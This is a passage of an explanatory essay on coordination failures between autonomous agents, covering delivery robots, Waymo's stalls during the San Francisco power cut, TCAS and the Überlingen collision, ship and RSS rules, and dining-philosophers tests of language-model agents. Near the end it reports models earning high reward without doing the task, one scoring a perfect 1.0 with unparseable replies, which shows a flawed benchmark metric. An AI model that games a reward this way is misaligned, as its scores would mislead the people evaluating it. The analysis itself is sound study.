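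Both scenes could be produced by a simple rule in which the software stops the machine when it predicts a collision and lets it move again when it no longer predicts one. Suppose someone walks towards the machine's path, so it stops. The person also stops, to see what it will do. Because the person is now standing still, the software no longer predicts a collision, and the machine starts again just as the person decides that it must be waiting. Each has responded to the other's last move, as in oscillation. The videos don't show what the software was doing, so this is only one possible explanation.

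A stop has to be very reliable before anyone can treat it as permission to go. With the payoffs from the earlier game of chicken, stepping out in front of a stopped car is worthwhile only if the chance of it starting to move is below 1 per cent. If one stopped car in 20 sets off at the wrong moment, pedestrians should stay on the kerb, even though the other 19 are waiting for them. Human drivers clear up such doubts with a gesture, the horn or a glance. *Driverless cars can cause chaos on roads* (Brown, 2024) criticises driverless cars for doing none of this. In the footage, the cars' most common response to anything unusual was to stop, including for a misplaced traffic cone and for another driver who was slow to enter a junction.

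Stopping may still have been better than driving on. Malmir and colleagues expected real people, unlike the simulated people in their study, to slow down for a stopped robot or walk around it, and the airport passengers did both. Nobody was hurt, and the confusion lasted only a few seconds.

Brown suggests that designers should treat gaps, speed, position and indicating as signals, as well as stopping. Stockholm University's *Timing challenge for self-driving cars* (2026) quotes him on how drivers show their intentions by speeding up or slowing down.

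In *Look Further*, Shiba, Obata and colleagues (2026) tested a delivery robot for apartment buildings that used its position as a signal. When someone was still 8 metres away, the robot moved from the middle of the corridor to the left, the customary side in Japan. The 42 participants rated this safer, smoother and more polite than a robot that stopped 1.2 metres from them, one that slowed down at that distance, and one that steered round them at the last moment. In a pilot study with ten people, moving aside at 6 metres felt uncomfortably close, and some found moving at 10 metres confusing.

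An older web survey by Tsui and colleagues, which Shiba and colleagues cite, found the opposite. Its participants rated a robot that stopped as the most polite and trustworthy, but they were watching video clips and did not have to get past it. In a corridor 1.6 metres wide, a robot 65 centimetres wide that stops in the middle leaves less than half a metre on either side, while one that has moved to the wall leaves up to 95 centimetres. The people in the corridor may have been rating the space the robot left them as much as the signal it gave. Moving over early also needs a clear view. When the robot met people at blind corners, no way of moving was significantly better than the others.

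### Who gets out of the way

In another airport scene, three people were queuing at a café when a robot headed for the gap between the first and the second. The man in front stepped forward and the two women behind him stepped back. The robot stopped in front of the opening and wiggled from side to side, and the second person moved again to widen the gap. Then the robot turned away and drove round the end of the queue, where the third person had to move as well. The people had made the kind of room that a cooperative planner counts on, but the robot did not use it.

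*Walking with Robots* cites several studies of pavement delivery robots, which also found that people do much of the adjusting. Passers-by clear the way for the robots, although companies present them as able to get around without help. In Tallinn, Dobrosovestnova and colleagues saw people free robots stuck in the snow.

On a pavement 1.2 metres wide, a robot 65 centimetres wide leaves a gap of 55 centimetres. Someone on foot can turn sideways or step briefly into the road, but someone in a wheelchair or on a mobility scooter usually can't get past, because the gap is too narrow and the kerb is in the way. If the robot stops and waits for them to pass, the two are deadlocked, and the person who is least able to reverse may have to do so. A trial in which all the participants can walk will not reveal this problem, however large it is.

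The airport's cleaners also did a lot of work to keep the robots out of trouble. When passengers streamed off a plane and a robot got stuck among them, a supervisor had to drive it away by hand. The staff preferred to run the robots at night, when the gates were quieter. The robots mostly avoided collisions and saved the cleaners some time, so the airport considered them a success. But serious disruptions were rare partly because of the cleaners' work, so their rarity is not a good measure of the software alone.

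### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to almost a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but sometimes a car also asks a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks out of caution in the early days of its service, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. This time the cars sent so many requests that a backlog formed, and cars waiting for an answer added to the traffic jams.

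Waymo (2026) reported to the California Public Utilities Commission that 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m., and that they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. The first lights had gone dark by noon, but the requests did not greatly exceed their usual number until about 5 p.m. Waymo suspended the service at about 5.55 p.m.

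Each car was doing something sensible, but too many cars were doing it at once. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) reports that Waymo employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars across the country. Suppose, with otherwise invented numbers, that 70 operators serve 800 cars and take one minute to answer each request. If every car drives for 20 minutes between requests, the operators keep up easily, and about 38 cars are stationary at any moment. If every car drives for only 5 minutes between requests, the operators fall behind, the average wait grows from one minute to more than six, and about 450 cars are stationary. The number of stationary cars rises almost twelvefold when each moving car asks for help four times as often.

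A test with a single car would not have revealed this, because the car would have received its answer after a minute in both cases. Human drivers also hesitate at dark traffic lights, but each can decide when to go without contacting a shared office.

So the cars first blocked the streets because they relied on the same fallback and a limited number of operators, not because they misjudged each other's movements. Mutual adjustment may have made the blockages worse later. Waymo attributes some of the 1,593 stops to congestion and other drivers' erratic behavior, and its own stationary cars had contributed to that congestion.

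*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's fire, police and emergency departments, describes the consequences. A stopped Waymo car held up an ambulance, which arrived 40 minutes late. Another blocked a fire crew on its way to a burning building. Seven reports concerned cars blocking public transport, one of which delayed a transit vehicle by 41 minutes.

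Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car that was blocking traffic at the substation. They got there at 2.20 p.m., more than two and a half hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog probably does not explain that case. The company's account may still be right about most of the stops.

The power cut also overloaded the arrangements for removing stopped cars. Between about 3 and 8 p.m., the city's emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The same problem had arisen six months earlier, when dispatchers made five calls totaling 38 minutes during another emergency without getting an effective response. KQED notes that, from July 2026, a California law requires companies to let first responders reach a person within 30 seconds.

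Waymo has since added an alert that reports any sudden rise in requests about dark traffic lights. It can also mark an area as having no power, so that the cars there can account for the outage and send fewer requests. This should reduce the demand on operators in the next power cut. It also gives the cars another shared source of error, since a mistake in marking an area would affect every car in it.

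It is less clear what would happen in a different emergency, such as an earthquake, when the cars might have many other reasons to ask for help. Philip Koopman, an expert on driverless cars at Carnegie Mellon University, said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require companies to prove they can handle such an emergency. At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives said they had improved staffing for major incidents but could not say how many people they had added. US Senator Markey (2026) found that companies' standards for remote operators vary widely, and asked the federal regulator to investigate.

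Other groups of driverless cars have stopped together. In January 2023, Jose Fermoso posted a friend's video of six cars from the company Cruise in San Francisco. According to the post, which Fortune (2023) reproduces, they stood at a junction for 20 minutes, two of them on the wrong side of the road. A video like this does not show why the cars stopped or whether they were waiting for each other.

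*Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that Waymo cars caught in holiday traffic in July 2026 ran out of charge and blocked the road for hours. A single traffic jam had again disabled several cars of the same fleet, though this time no cautious rule was to blame.

### Sensing faults

Many failures in public places have little to do with mutual adjustment. One test is whether the machine would still have failed if everyone else had followed fixed paths regardless of what it did. The family at the kerb would not have stepped out if the car had not stopped for them, so that was a failure of mutual adjustment. The University of Copenhagen also mentions driverless cars in San Francisco that overreacted to fog, stopped and blocked traffic. This was a sensing fault because the cars would have stopped however other drivers behaved, although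 the resulting jam involved those drivers too.

The worst case that Brown discusses was also mainly a sensing fault. In October 2023, a car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who then ended up under a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle detected a collision and stopped. It then tried to pull over to avoid creating a further hazard, and dragged the person about 6 metres. A human driver would have known that the person was still there. This case also complicates the criticism of stopping, because the Cruise vehicle did harm by moving again to get out of the way.

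Driverless cars can get in the way of emergency services for either reason. In July 2026 the head of the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, wrote to developers about a "clear pattern" of interference with first responders. Some cars had driven into active emergency scenes, and others had blocked ambulances and firefighters. A car that drives into an emergency scene has probably not recognised it, so better predictions of how firefighters will react to the car would not help. If a car recognises a fire engine and still stops in front of it, the problem is instead that it hasn't made room for the crew.

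When a driverless car is in the way, San Francisco's firefighters first try to direct it with hand signals. If that fails, they talk to the company through the car's external speaker and microphone, and if the company can't move the car remotely, the firefighters may have to drive it away. Each step takes a firefighter away from the emergency. Waymo told KQED that first responders had moved its cars twice during the power cut, but the city's records show at least four cases.

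Some faults involve no negotiation, so better models of cooperation would not have prevented them. Stanford CIS, a law-school centre that studies the internet and society, lists Waymo cars that failed to stop for school buses and one that failed to detect a stowaway in the boot.

### Do people exploit cautious machines?

Millard-Ball's model predicts that pedestrians will take advantage of cars that always yield. The blog post *How's how robocars might drive in the most chaotic of cities* similarly predicts that people will be tempted to walk and drive as if the cars weren't there. Both are plausible, but they are predictions rather than observed behavior.

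People play with robots. Museum visitors blocked RHINO to hear its horn, and *Walking with Robots* cites early observations of children who discovered that they could play with a robot's sensors. So people can quickly learn what makes a robot stop. But this play is weak evidence about whether people would keep exploiting that knowledge, because children may get bored with a robot, whereas a commuter who can make cars stop saves time every morning.

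In several of the filmed encounters, people were considerate towards the machines. The family at the kerb tried to let the car go first, and people in the café queue made room for the robot. This is only weak evidence against exploitation, because the researchers chose the airport partly because people there meet a robot once and have to rely on their general expectations, so they have no chance to learn how to exploit it.

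A better test would be to film the same crossing for a year and measure how close pedestrians let a car come before they step out. If that distance shrank over the year for driverless cars but not for other cars, it would be good evidence that pedestrians were learning to rely on the driverless cars' caution. A difference in the first week would be harder to interpret, since some people may already trust the technology and others may be curious and testing it.

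Companies may have commercial reasons to make their cars more assertive, whether or not people exploit them. The blog post argues that programmers' instinct is to make cars timid, and that a timid driver can't operate in some cities. After the power cut, Waymo announced updates that would let its cars cross dark junctions "more decisively", a narrow change in how assertively they drive. Waymo made the change to reduce the backlog of requests, and did not mention pedestrians or drivers taking advantage of its cars.

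But people may expect the old behaviour after the update. For example, a driver who has learned that Waymo cars hesitate at dark junctions may go out of turn in front of one that no longer hesitates.

### What incident reports leave out

The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight on the day of the power cut, compared with six on the previous Saturday. This is good evidence that the day was unusual, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the city counted reports and did not know how many encounters had gone smoothly. The city also warns that its staff left many incidents unrecorded because they had more urgent work.

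Waymo's count, by contrast, probably includes stops that caused no trouble. It covers every stop of at least two minutes that met the commission's definition, and the company says that some were routine, such as waiting behind another stationary vehicle. Waymo logged about 38 stops for every incident that the city identified, over slightly different hours. The number of stops that caused trouble presumably lies between the two counts. Waymo also reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but dividing its stops by that figure would not give the rate at which cars stopped at dark junctions, because an unknown number of the stops happened elsewhere.

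KQED and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, both misreported the 1,593 stops as more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, although only 829 robotaxis were in the area.

The number of incidents can rise without the cars getting worse. The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026) describes a fleet spreading to 15 US cities. If a fleet doubles and its incidents increase by half, incidents per car fall by a quarter. People may also become more likely to report a stopped car after reading about others in the news, or less likely once they are used to seeing them.

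Waymo says that its cars have 88 per cent fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers in San Francisco. That figure is consistent with everything the city reported, because crash figures don't include incidents in which a car holds up an ambulance without crashing. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that also found fewer serious crashes but new problems, including disrupted emergency responses and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Weighing the new problems against the reduction in crashes would require knowing how often the delays happen and how much harm they do.

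The video studies show in detail how a misunderstanding develops, but they can't be used to estimate those rates because the clips were selected. Brown and colleagues picked 40 noteworthy moments from their six hours at the airport, and enthusiasts chose which of their drives to upload to YouTube.

Companies have more of the necessary data. Waymo at first claimed that its figures for the power cut were confidential, then released them three weeks later. It kept that claim for the stoppage data in its quarterly reports, so the city can't see how long each stop lasted or whether the cars tend to stop near fire stations and hospitals.

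## Rules of priority for aircraft, ships and cars

The family at the kerb could not tell whether the driverless car was giving way to them. Pilots and ships' officers face this problem less often, because international rules specify in advance what each craft must do when two meet. In the game of chicken, such a priority rule prevented both collisions and standoffs, as long as both agents trusted it.

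### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft apart. If they fail, the last safeguard is TCAS, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, which needs no ground equipment. A TCAS unit sends radio queries to nearby aircraft, whose transponders reply automatically, and uses the replies to work out each aircraft's distance, bearing and altitude. It then estimates the time until the two aircraft are closest. Above about 20,000 feet, a voice announces "traffic, traffic" 48 seconds before that point, and at 35 seconds the unit issues a resolution advisory, an order such as "climb, climb" or "descend, descend". The pilots fly the manoeuvre themselves, and the advisory is calculated on the assumption that they will start within five seconds and reach a rate of 1,500 feet a minute.

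To choose a direction, the unit calculates how close the two aircraft would come if its own aircraft climbed and if it descended. It normally chooses the direction that gives more separation, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough separation without doing so. It then sends the other aircraft a message that rules out the same direction. If one unit has chosen to climb, the other may choose only among downward advisories. Usually one unit detects the threat slightly earlier, so it chooses first and the other takes the opposite direction.

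Occasionally both units choose to climb at the same moment, before either has received a message from the other. Each transponder has a unique 24-bit address, and the aircraft with the higher address reverses its choice. The address has nothing to do with the aircraft's size or speed, but breaking the symmetry only requires that both units can compare the two numbers and always get the same answer.

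### The collision at Überlingen

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing cargo aircraft flying from Bergamo to Brussels approached each other at right angles over southern Germany, both at 36,000 feet. BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), the official account by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute from the flight recorders and the Tupolev's TCAS computer.

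| Seconds before the collision | Event |
|---|---|
| 50 | TCAS warns both crews of traffic |
| 43 | The controller starts telling the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | The Tupolev starts to descend. TCAS orders it to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 34 | The Boeing's pilot begins to obey |
| 29 | The controller repeats the order to the Tupolev |
| 22 | TCAS orders the Boeing to descend faster |
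| 13 | The Boeing's crew reports a "TCAS descent", but the controller does not hear it |
| 8 | TCAS orders the Tupolev to climb faster |
| 0 | The aircraft collide at 34,890 feet |

All 71 people on board the two aircraft died. Both aircraft had descended about 1,100 feet. If only one had done so, they would have passed about 1,100 feet apart, slightly more than the vertical separation controllers must maintain at that altitude. BFU concludes that the controller's order, although late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened.

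The controller was handling all of Zurich's airspace alone while a colleague rested. He was working at two screens with different scales and on two radio frequencies, and a delayed Airbus was distracting him. Maintenance work had disabled the visual alert that would have shown him the conflict two and a half minutes before the collision. It had also cut the direct telephone lines, so a controller in Karlsruhe who had seen the danger tried eleven times to call him but could not get through. Once he saw the Tupolev descending, he believed he had solved the problem and turned back to the Airbus, unaware that TCAS had directed the Boeing to descend too.

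In the Tupolev, a pilot with no official role on the flight pointed out that TCAS was ordering a climb. The captain answered, "He is guiding us down." BFU finds the captain's decision to follow the controller understandable from his point of view, because the controller had mentioned the conflicting traffic and sounded urgent. The controller then repeated the order to descend, but said the other aircraft was to the Tupolev's right when it was on the left.

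The rulebooks did not settle the matter either. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited any manoeuvre against a TCAS advisory, while another described lookout and the controller's instructions as the most important means of avoiding collisions. The manufacturer's guide called TCAS a "backup" to air traffic control. The international procedures left pilots free to use their best judgement. A leaflet from a group of European regulators clearly told pilots to follow TCAS if it conflicted with the controller, but the leaflet had no legal force for aircraft registered in Russia and Bahrain.

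Under a third rule, from the general rules of the air, an aircraft coming from the left gives way and the other keeps its heading and speed. The Boeing came from the Tupolev's left, so by right of way alone the Tupolev should have kept its heading and speed. But the controller ordered it to descend, and TCAS instructed it to climb.

### What changed in procedures and software

In October 2002 BFU recommended that ICAO, the United Nations agency that sets the rules for civil aviation, require pilots to follow a TCAS advisory unless doing so would be too dangerous. This would apply even if a controller ordered something else before, during or after the advisory. According to Code7700's *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*, written by a pilot, ICAO now agrees that TCAS comes first.

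BFU also recommended that aircraft transmit their advisories to controllers automatically. Under existing procedures, controllers were not to interfere once a pilot had reported an advisory, but they had to receive the report first. At Überlingen the Boeing's crew took 23 seconds to report their advisory, partly because the radio frequency was busy, and the aircraft collided 13 seconds later. The investigators doubt that the controller could have worked out a safe instruction in time, even if he had realised that both aircraft were descending. Ranking TCAS above the controller works better in such an emergency, because the controller doesn't have to do anything and the pilots know both instructions.

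The software had a weakness too. Version 7.0 of TCAS, which both aircraft carried, could reverse its advisories if an aircraft flew against them. A reversal would have had the Boeing climb while the Tupolev kept descending. But it required, among other conditions, that the aircraft already be more than 100 feet apart in altitude, with the Boeing above the Tupolev. Because they were descending at similar rates, they were still within 100 feet of each other eight seconds before the collision. The software also ruled out reversals in the first nine seconds after an advisory and the last four before the predicted collision.

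The designers had set these conditions to prevent frequent reversals, which would have undermined pilots' trust. A reversal can also make things worse. If the Tupolev's crew had begun to climb just as TCAS instructed the Boeing to climb, both aircraft would have kept climbing until someone corrected again. A second reversal may not help, for the same reason as in a reciprocal dance, and TCAS permits only one reversal in an encounter between two equipped aircraft.

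MIT Lincoln Laboratory (2018) traces the eventual correction to a 2004 proposal, made after European observations of encounters in which one aircraft did not obey its advisory. The *SIR Final Report* (2004) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic management organisation, describes similar failures when only one aircraft has TCAS or the other's unit is not issuing advisories. TCAS version 7.1 checks for two aircraft that are both climbing or both descending at nearly the same altitude, and can then reverse the advisories.

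The new version also replaced an ambiguous order, "adjust vertical speed, adjust", with "level off, level off". EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012) explains that some pilots had responded to the old order by climbing or descending faster, when the correct response was always to reduce their vertical speed. The change removed one cause of disobedience, and the new reversal logic limited the harm when pilots still disobeyed.

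### ACAS X in 2026

ACAS X is the intended successor to TCAS, and the US aviation regulator, the FAA, has funded its development since 2008. TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. ACAS X instead uses a statistical model of how aircraft move and a set of penalties for outcomes such as near collisions and unnecessary alerts. A computer works out in advance which advisory has the lowest expected penalty in each situation, using dynamic programming, a method that solves a problem backwards from its possible endings (SKYbrary's *ACAS X* (2025) gives an outline). The unit on board then looks up the advisory in a table. ACAS X still relies on an assumption about how other aircraft will behave, but that assumption is now in the statistical model instead of the rules.

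AIN's *KDCA Crash Places Spotlight on Collision Avoidance* (2026) reports that ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, is approved in Europe but not yet in service. The European rule requires larger aircraft to carry either ACAS Xa or TCAS version 7.1, according to Aviacionline's *Nuevos sistemas ACAS Xa aprobados para el espacio aéreo europeo*, so airlines can keep their current systems. In the United States, existing rules would require ACAS Xa only on completely new aircraft types. A product manager at ACSS, which makes both systems, therefore expects ACAS Xa to arrive between 2035 and 2040.

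Legislation could speed up the switch from TCAS to ACAS X. In January 2025 a mid-air collision near Reagan airport in Washington killed 67 people. It happened below the altitude at which TCAS stops issuing advisories, a limit meant to avoid sending aircraft into the ground. US accident investigators want airliners to switch to ACAS X, and want the FAA to study whether it could safely issue advisories at lower altitudes. By June 2026 each house of Congress had passed a bill on collision avoidance, but the two had not agreed on a common text. One bill would have a committee consider which aircraft need ACAS Xa, and the other would require the FAA to draw up a plan, but neither sets a date for replacing TCAS.

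Equipment that depends on other people's equipment can also be slow to spread. AIN quotes Fabrice Kunzi, president of the avionics company Avidyne, on receivers that show pilots the positions other aircraft broadcast. Kunzi says the receivers become more useful as other operators equip, so everyone waits for someone else to go first. This is closer to the four careful drivers at a junction than to a prisoner's dilemma, as he calls it, because in a prisoner's dilemma each side would refuse even if the others had already agreed. A legal deadline for installing the equipment could end the wait.

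### Ships that meet head-on

The international collision regulations of 1972 require two powered ships that meet head-on, or nearly so, to turn to starboard (right), so that each passes on the other's left side. Each ship therefore knows which way the other should turn. When the paths of two such ships cross, the ship that has the other on its right gives way, and the other keeps its course and speed.

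Officers have to recognise which situation they are in before they can apply the right rule. Suppose two ships approach each other on parallel, opposite courses 200 metres apart, each with the other slightly to its right, and will draw level in 200 seconds. The officer on ship A considers this a head-on meeting and turns right, which moves the ship sideways at 2 metres a second. The officer on ship B thinks they will pass safely on their right-hand sides and turns slightly left to add room, which moves that ship sideways at 1 metre a second. Because the ships face opposite ways, both turns move them in the same direction, so the gap between their paths shrinks by 1 metre a second and reaches zero as they draw level.

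As at Überlingen, each manoeuvre would have been safe without the other. If only A turned, it would cross B's line early and pass 200 metres away on the other side. If only B turned, the ships would pass 400 metres apart. When both turn, A gains 1 metre a second on B, and they collide after 200 seconds.

The regulations guard against such mistakes. An officer who is unsure whether a meeting is head-on must assume that it is. The ship that should keep its course may act as soon as it becomes clear that the other is not giving way, and must act once the other can no longer prevent the collision alone. These rules protect against a ship that does nothing, but if the ship with priority acts just as the other begins a late turn, both may again move the same way. The ship with priority must therefore avoid turning left for a ship on its left, if circumstances permit.

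When ships can't see each other in fog, the rules for head-on meetings and crossings don't apply. Neither ship has priority, and both must act early if radar shows a risk of collision. An officer who expects the other ship to hold its course could therefore be relying on a rule that no longer applies.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for cars

Road rules say who should give way, but phrases such as "a safe distance" leave a lot to a driver's judgement, and software needs a number. In 2017 Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns several principles of careful driving into formulas. For a car following another in the same direction, the minimum safe gap is:

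d = v<sub>r</sub>ρ + ½aρ² + (v<sub>r</sub> + aρ)² / 2b<sub>min</sub> − v<sub>f</sub>² / 2b<sub>max</sub>

Here v<sub>r</sub> is the rear car's speed and v<sub>f</sub> is the front car's. The rear car's response time is ρ, and a is its maximum acceleration during that time. It then brakes at b<sub>min</sub> or harder, while the front car brakes at no more than b<sub>max</sub>. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

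Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 metres a second and the rear car's response time is 1 second. The rear car may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time and will then brake at 4 m/s² or more, while the front car may brake at up to 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car covers 21 metres before it responds and reaches 22 metres a second. It then needs another 60.5 metres to stop, for a total of 81.5 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the gap has to be at least 56.5 metres.

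More than half of this gap comes from assuming the two cars brake at different rates. If the rear car also reliably braked at 8 m/s², 26.25 metres would be enough.

RSS has similar rules for sideways distance, blocked views and right of way. A car with priority must still brake for someone who ignores that priority, because RSS's designers hold that a driver should not take right of way that others have not given. The central claim is that no collision occurs if every road user keeps to the rules and the assumed limits on braking and response are correct. A car that complies should not cause a collision, but it can still be in one. For example, a car waiting at a red light with a wall in front of it cannot avoid being hit if the driver of a lorry behind it fails to brake.

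The formula is simple to check, so most criticism concerns its assumptions. If worn tyres mean that the rear car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 76.7 metres, and a car that keeps 56.5 metres may crash while its software shows a safe gap. If the front car hits a stationary lorry and stops almost at once, its deceleration is much greater than 8 m/s², and the rear car needs 81.5 metres. The proof also assumes that the software detects the other car and measures its speed correctly.

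More cautious assumptions make the car less useful. With cars 4.5 metres long, gaps of 56.5 metres let about 1,180 cars an hour through each lane, compared with about 1,620 if drivers keep 2 seconds behind the car in front. Other drivers may also move into the longer gap. The car then has to drop back to restore it, which encourages another driver to move in. The theorem doesn't determine how much of this is acceptable, so people have to decide.

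### Two sets of rules at once

TCAS, the head-on rule and RSS each prescribe what a party should do and guarantee safety if stated assumptions about the other parties hold. Computer scientists call this an assume-guarantee contract, and the theorem about reciprocal velocity obstacles has the same form. Contracts are compatible if each party guarantees at least what the others assume about it. In the example, the front car guarantees not to brake harder than 8 m/s², which is what the rear car assumes.

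Each party's guarantee rests on the other's, but the reasoning is sound rather than circular if each promises to behave correctly for the next moment as long as everyone else has done so up to now. If all start safely, nobody can be the first to break the contract. If somebody breaks it anyway, the others' guarantees lapse too, and they need a separate rule for what to do next, such as a TCAS reversal or the permission for a ship with priority to act.

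At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew obeyed TCAS, which could keep the aircraft apart if both crews obeyed it. The Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, whose order would have worked if the Boeing had stayed level. Checking either system separately would not have revealed the problem, because each relied on the unstated assumption that nothing else was directing the aircraft at the same time.

Ranking the authorities resolves conflicting instructions only if everyone uses the same ranking. The Tupolev's manual clearly ranked ground warnings above TCAS, but it was unclear about whether TCAS or the controller came first. Two crews with clear but different rankings could have collided in the same way.

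Two sets of rules can also clash without any authority giving orders. Suppose one company programs its cars to assume that any car behind will brake at 8 m/s², and another programs its cars to guarantee braking of only 4 m/s². A car from the first company pulls in 30 metres ahead of one from the second, both at 20 m/s. The first car's settings require a gap of only 26.25 metres. If it then has to brake hard, the car behind needs 56.5 metres and may hit it, although each car's software has followed its own version of RSS. To prevent this, the companies would have to agree on the numbers as well as the formula.

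Conventions can cause collisions even when everyone obeys them perfectly. If a driver who keeps left meets one who keeps right, both end up on the same side of the road. Researchers have also set up this kind of clash between language models. Countries avoid it on the roads by tying the rule to the place, so a British driver in France keeps right. This works because a border is easy to see and drivers on both sides of it know which rule applies. Authority passed from the controller to TCAS at a particular moment, which the controller had no way to see. He began to give his order seven seconds before TCAS issued its own.

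## Coordination experiments with language-model agents

A language model such as GPT or Claude becomes an agent when software describes a situation to it in text (the prompt), carries out the action it writes back, and then describes the new situation. Developers now run these agents in teams, sometimes with models from different companies working on the same code. When two agents try to use the same thing at once, they face much the same problem as two people who reach a door together.

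For *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, Hammond and colleagues tuned two models to follow opposite conventions for emergency vehicles, then tested them together in a simple driving scenario. The pair failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 runs, compared with 2 of 40 for untuned models. Because the researchers chose the conflicting conventions, the result doesn't show how often separately developed agents would disagree. The models are also several generations old now. Later experiments leave the agents to find a rule for themselves.

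### Five agents and five forks

Computer scientists have studied deadlock since the 1960s with a puzzle called the dining philosophers. Five philosophers sit round a table with one fork between each pair of neighbours, and each needs two forks to eat. If each picks up the fork on their left at the same moment, no forks remain and nobody can eat.

In *DPBench* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), copies of the same model fill all five seats. A game lasts up to 30 steps, and at each step an agent can grab the left fork, grab the right one, let go or wait. In the main test, all five agents act at once and can't talk to each other. A game counts as deadlocked as soon as every fork is taken and no agent holds two, even though any agent could still put its fork down.

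| Agents | Games | Deadlocked | Meals per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 30 | 13% | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20 | 25% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 20 | 55% | 0.46 |
| Grok 4.1 | 20 | 70% | 0.44 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 30 | 77% | 0.27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 30 | 90% | 0.15 |

The random players deadlocked least because they kept hesitating and dropping forks, not because they shared well. Claude and Grok deadlocked several times as often but still ate about 50 per cent more than the random players. With so few games, GPT-5.2's true deadlock rate could be anywhere from 11 to 47 per cent, which overlaps the range for random play. The order of the models in the middle of the table is also uncertain, but the difference between GPT-5.2 and Gemini is too large to be due to chance.

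Hasan and BusiReddyGari then tested Gemini, the worst performer, under different conditions. When the agents exchanged three rounds of messages before each move, deadlocks fell from 27 of 30 games to none of 20. With five rounds, one game in 20 deadlocked. A single round barely helped, leaving 26 deadlocks in 30 games, and it did not help Llama either.

One reason is that in a single round all the agents write before reading. Five copies can all announce that they will take the left fork, and only a second round lets one of them change its plan in reply. TCAS units avoid this because one usually chooses first, and their addresses settle ties. Another possible reason is that the messages arrived too late. The paper describes the single round as coming before each move, but the printed prompts suggest that the agents wrote their message and action in the same reply. If so, their neighbours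 read the first message only after the first grab, when the table may already have been deadlocked. The result would then show that late messages are useless, and a single round before acting might do better.

One extra paragraph in the prompt worked as well as three rounds of messages, which need four to five times as many calls to the model. In one version, even-numbered philosophers took the right fork first and odd-numbered ones the left. In another, everyone sometimes waited a turn or two before taking a fork. Neither version produced a deadlock in 20 games, so either a number or a random delay was enough to break the symmetry. The numbering rule gave 0.73 meals per step and the delays only 0.28, but philosophers shared meals less equally under the numbering rule than in any other condition. A prompt that listed the possible actions without mentioning a goal led to deadlock in all 20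 games. Twenty games without a deadlock are compatible with a true deadlock rate of up to 16 per cent, and only Gemini received these instructions.

### Waiting, larger tables and reward without meals

When the agents acted one after another, GPT-5.2, Gemini, Llama and the random players never deadlocked, but Claude did in 12 of 20 games and Grok in 5 of 20. The Claude agents spent about 36 per cent of their moves waiting, compared with 11 per cent for Gemini. These deadlocks were standoffs in which agents kept waiting until the game ran out of steps, rather than the circular kind in which each philosopher holds one fork. Gemini did poorly even without deadlock, as its five agents together ate fewer than two meals in 30 steps.

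Larger groups did better. With ten agents at the table, Gemini deadlocked in 3 of 30 games. Hasan and BusiReddyGari point out that a deadlock now requires all ten forks to be taken at once, which is one of many more possible arrangements, but this doesn't explain so large a drop. If the 90 per cent deadlock rate at a table of five meant that each agent independently made the choice that leads to deadlock 98 per cent of the time, a table of ten would still deadlock in about 81 per cent of games. Something else must have changed, perhaps the way Gemini plays when the prompt mentions ten philosophers. The improvement was real, since each agent also ate almost four times as much.

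Memory made no detectable difference. Gemini deadlocked in 17 of 20 games when it could see the last three steps and in 18 of 20 when it could see the last five. Memory of earlier steps can't help if a game is lost on the first grab.

A June 2026 follow-up, *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers* (Hasan and BusiReddyGari, 2026), tested newer models in a different version of the game, with five rounds in which the philosophers take turns in random order. When all five philosophers were copies of the same model, they deadlocked in 10 per cent of games for both Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2, 30 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 53 per cent for GPT-5.4. The rules differ too much from the earlier ones for these results to show whether models have improved.

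The more useful finding concerns the score. Each game earned the following reward:

reward = 1 if no deadlock + 0.5 × (meals eaten / 25) − 0.3 × (variance of meals) − 0.1 × (share of idle actions)

Mistral-Small 24B scored 0.83, close to the 0.87 of Claude Opus 4.7, without eating any meals. Under the formula, the first meal lowers the reward. When one of five philosophers has eaten once and the others have not eaten, the meal adds 0.02, but the variance in meals rises to 0.16, which subtracts 0.048. In a separate test, another model received a perfect 1.0 even though the software could not parse any of its replies as actions.

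### Predicting a copy of oneself

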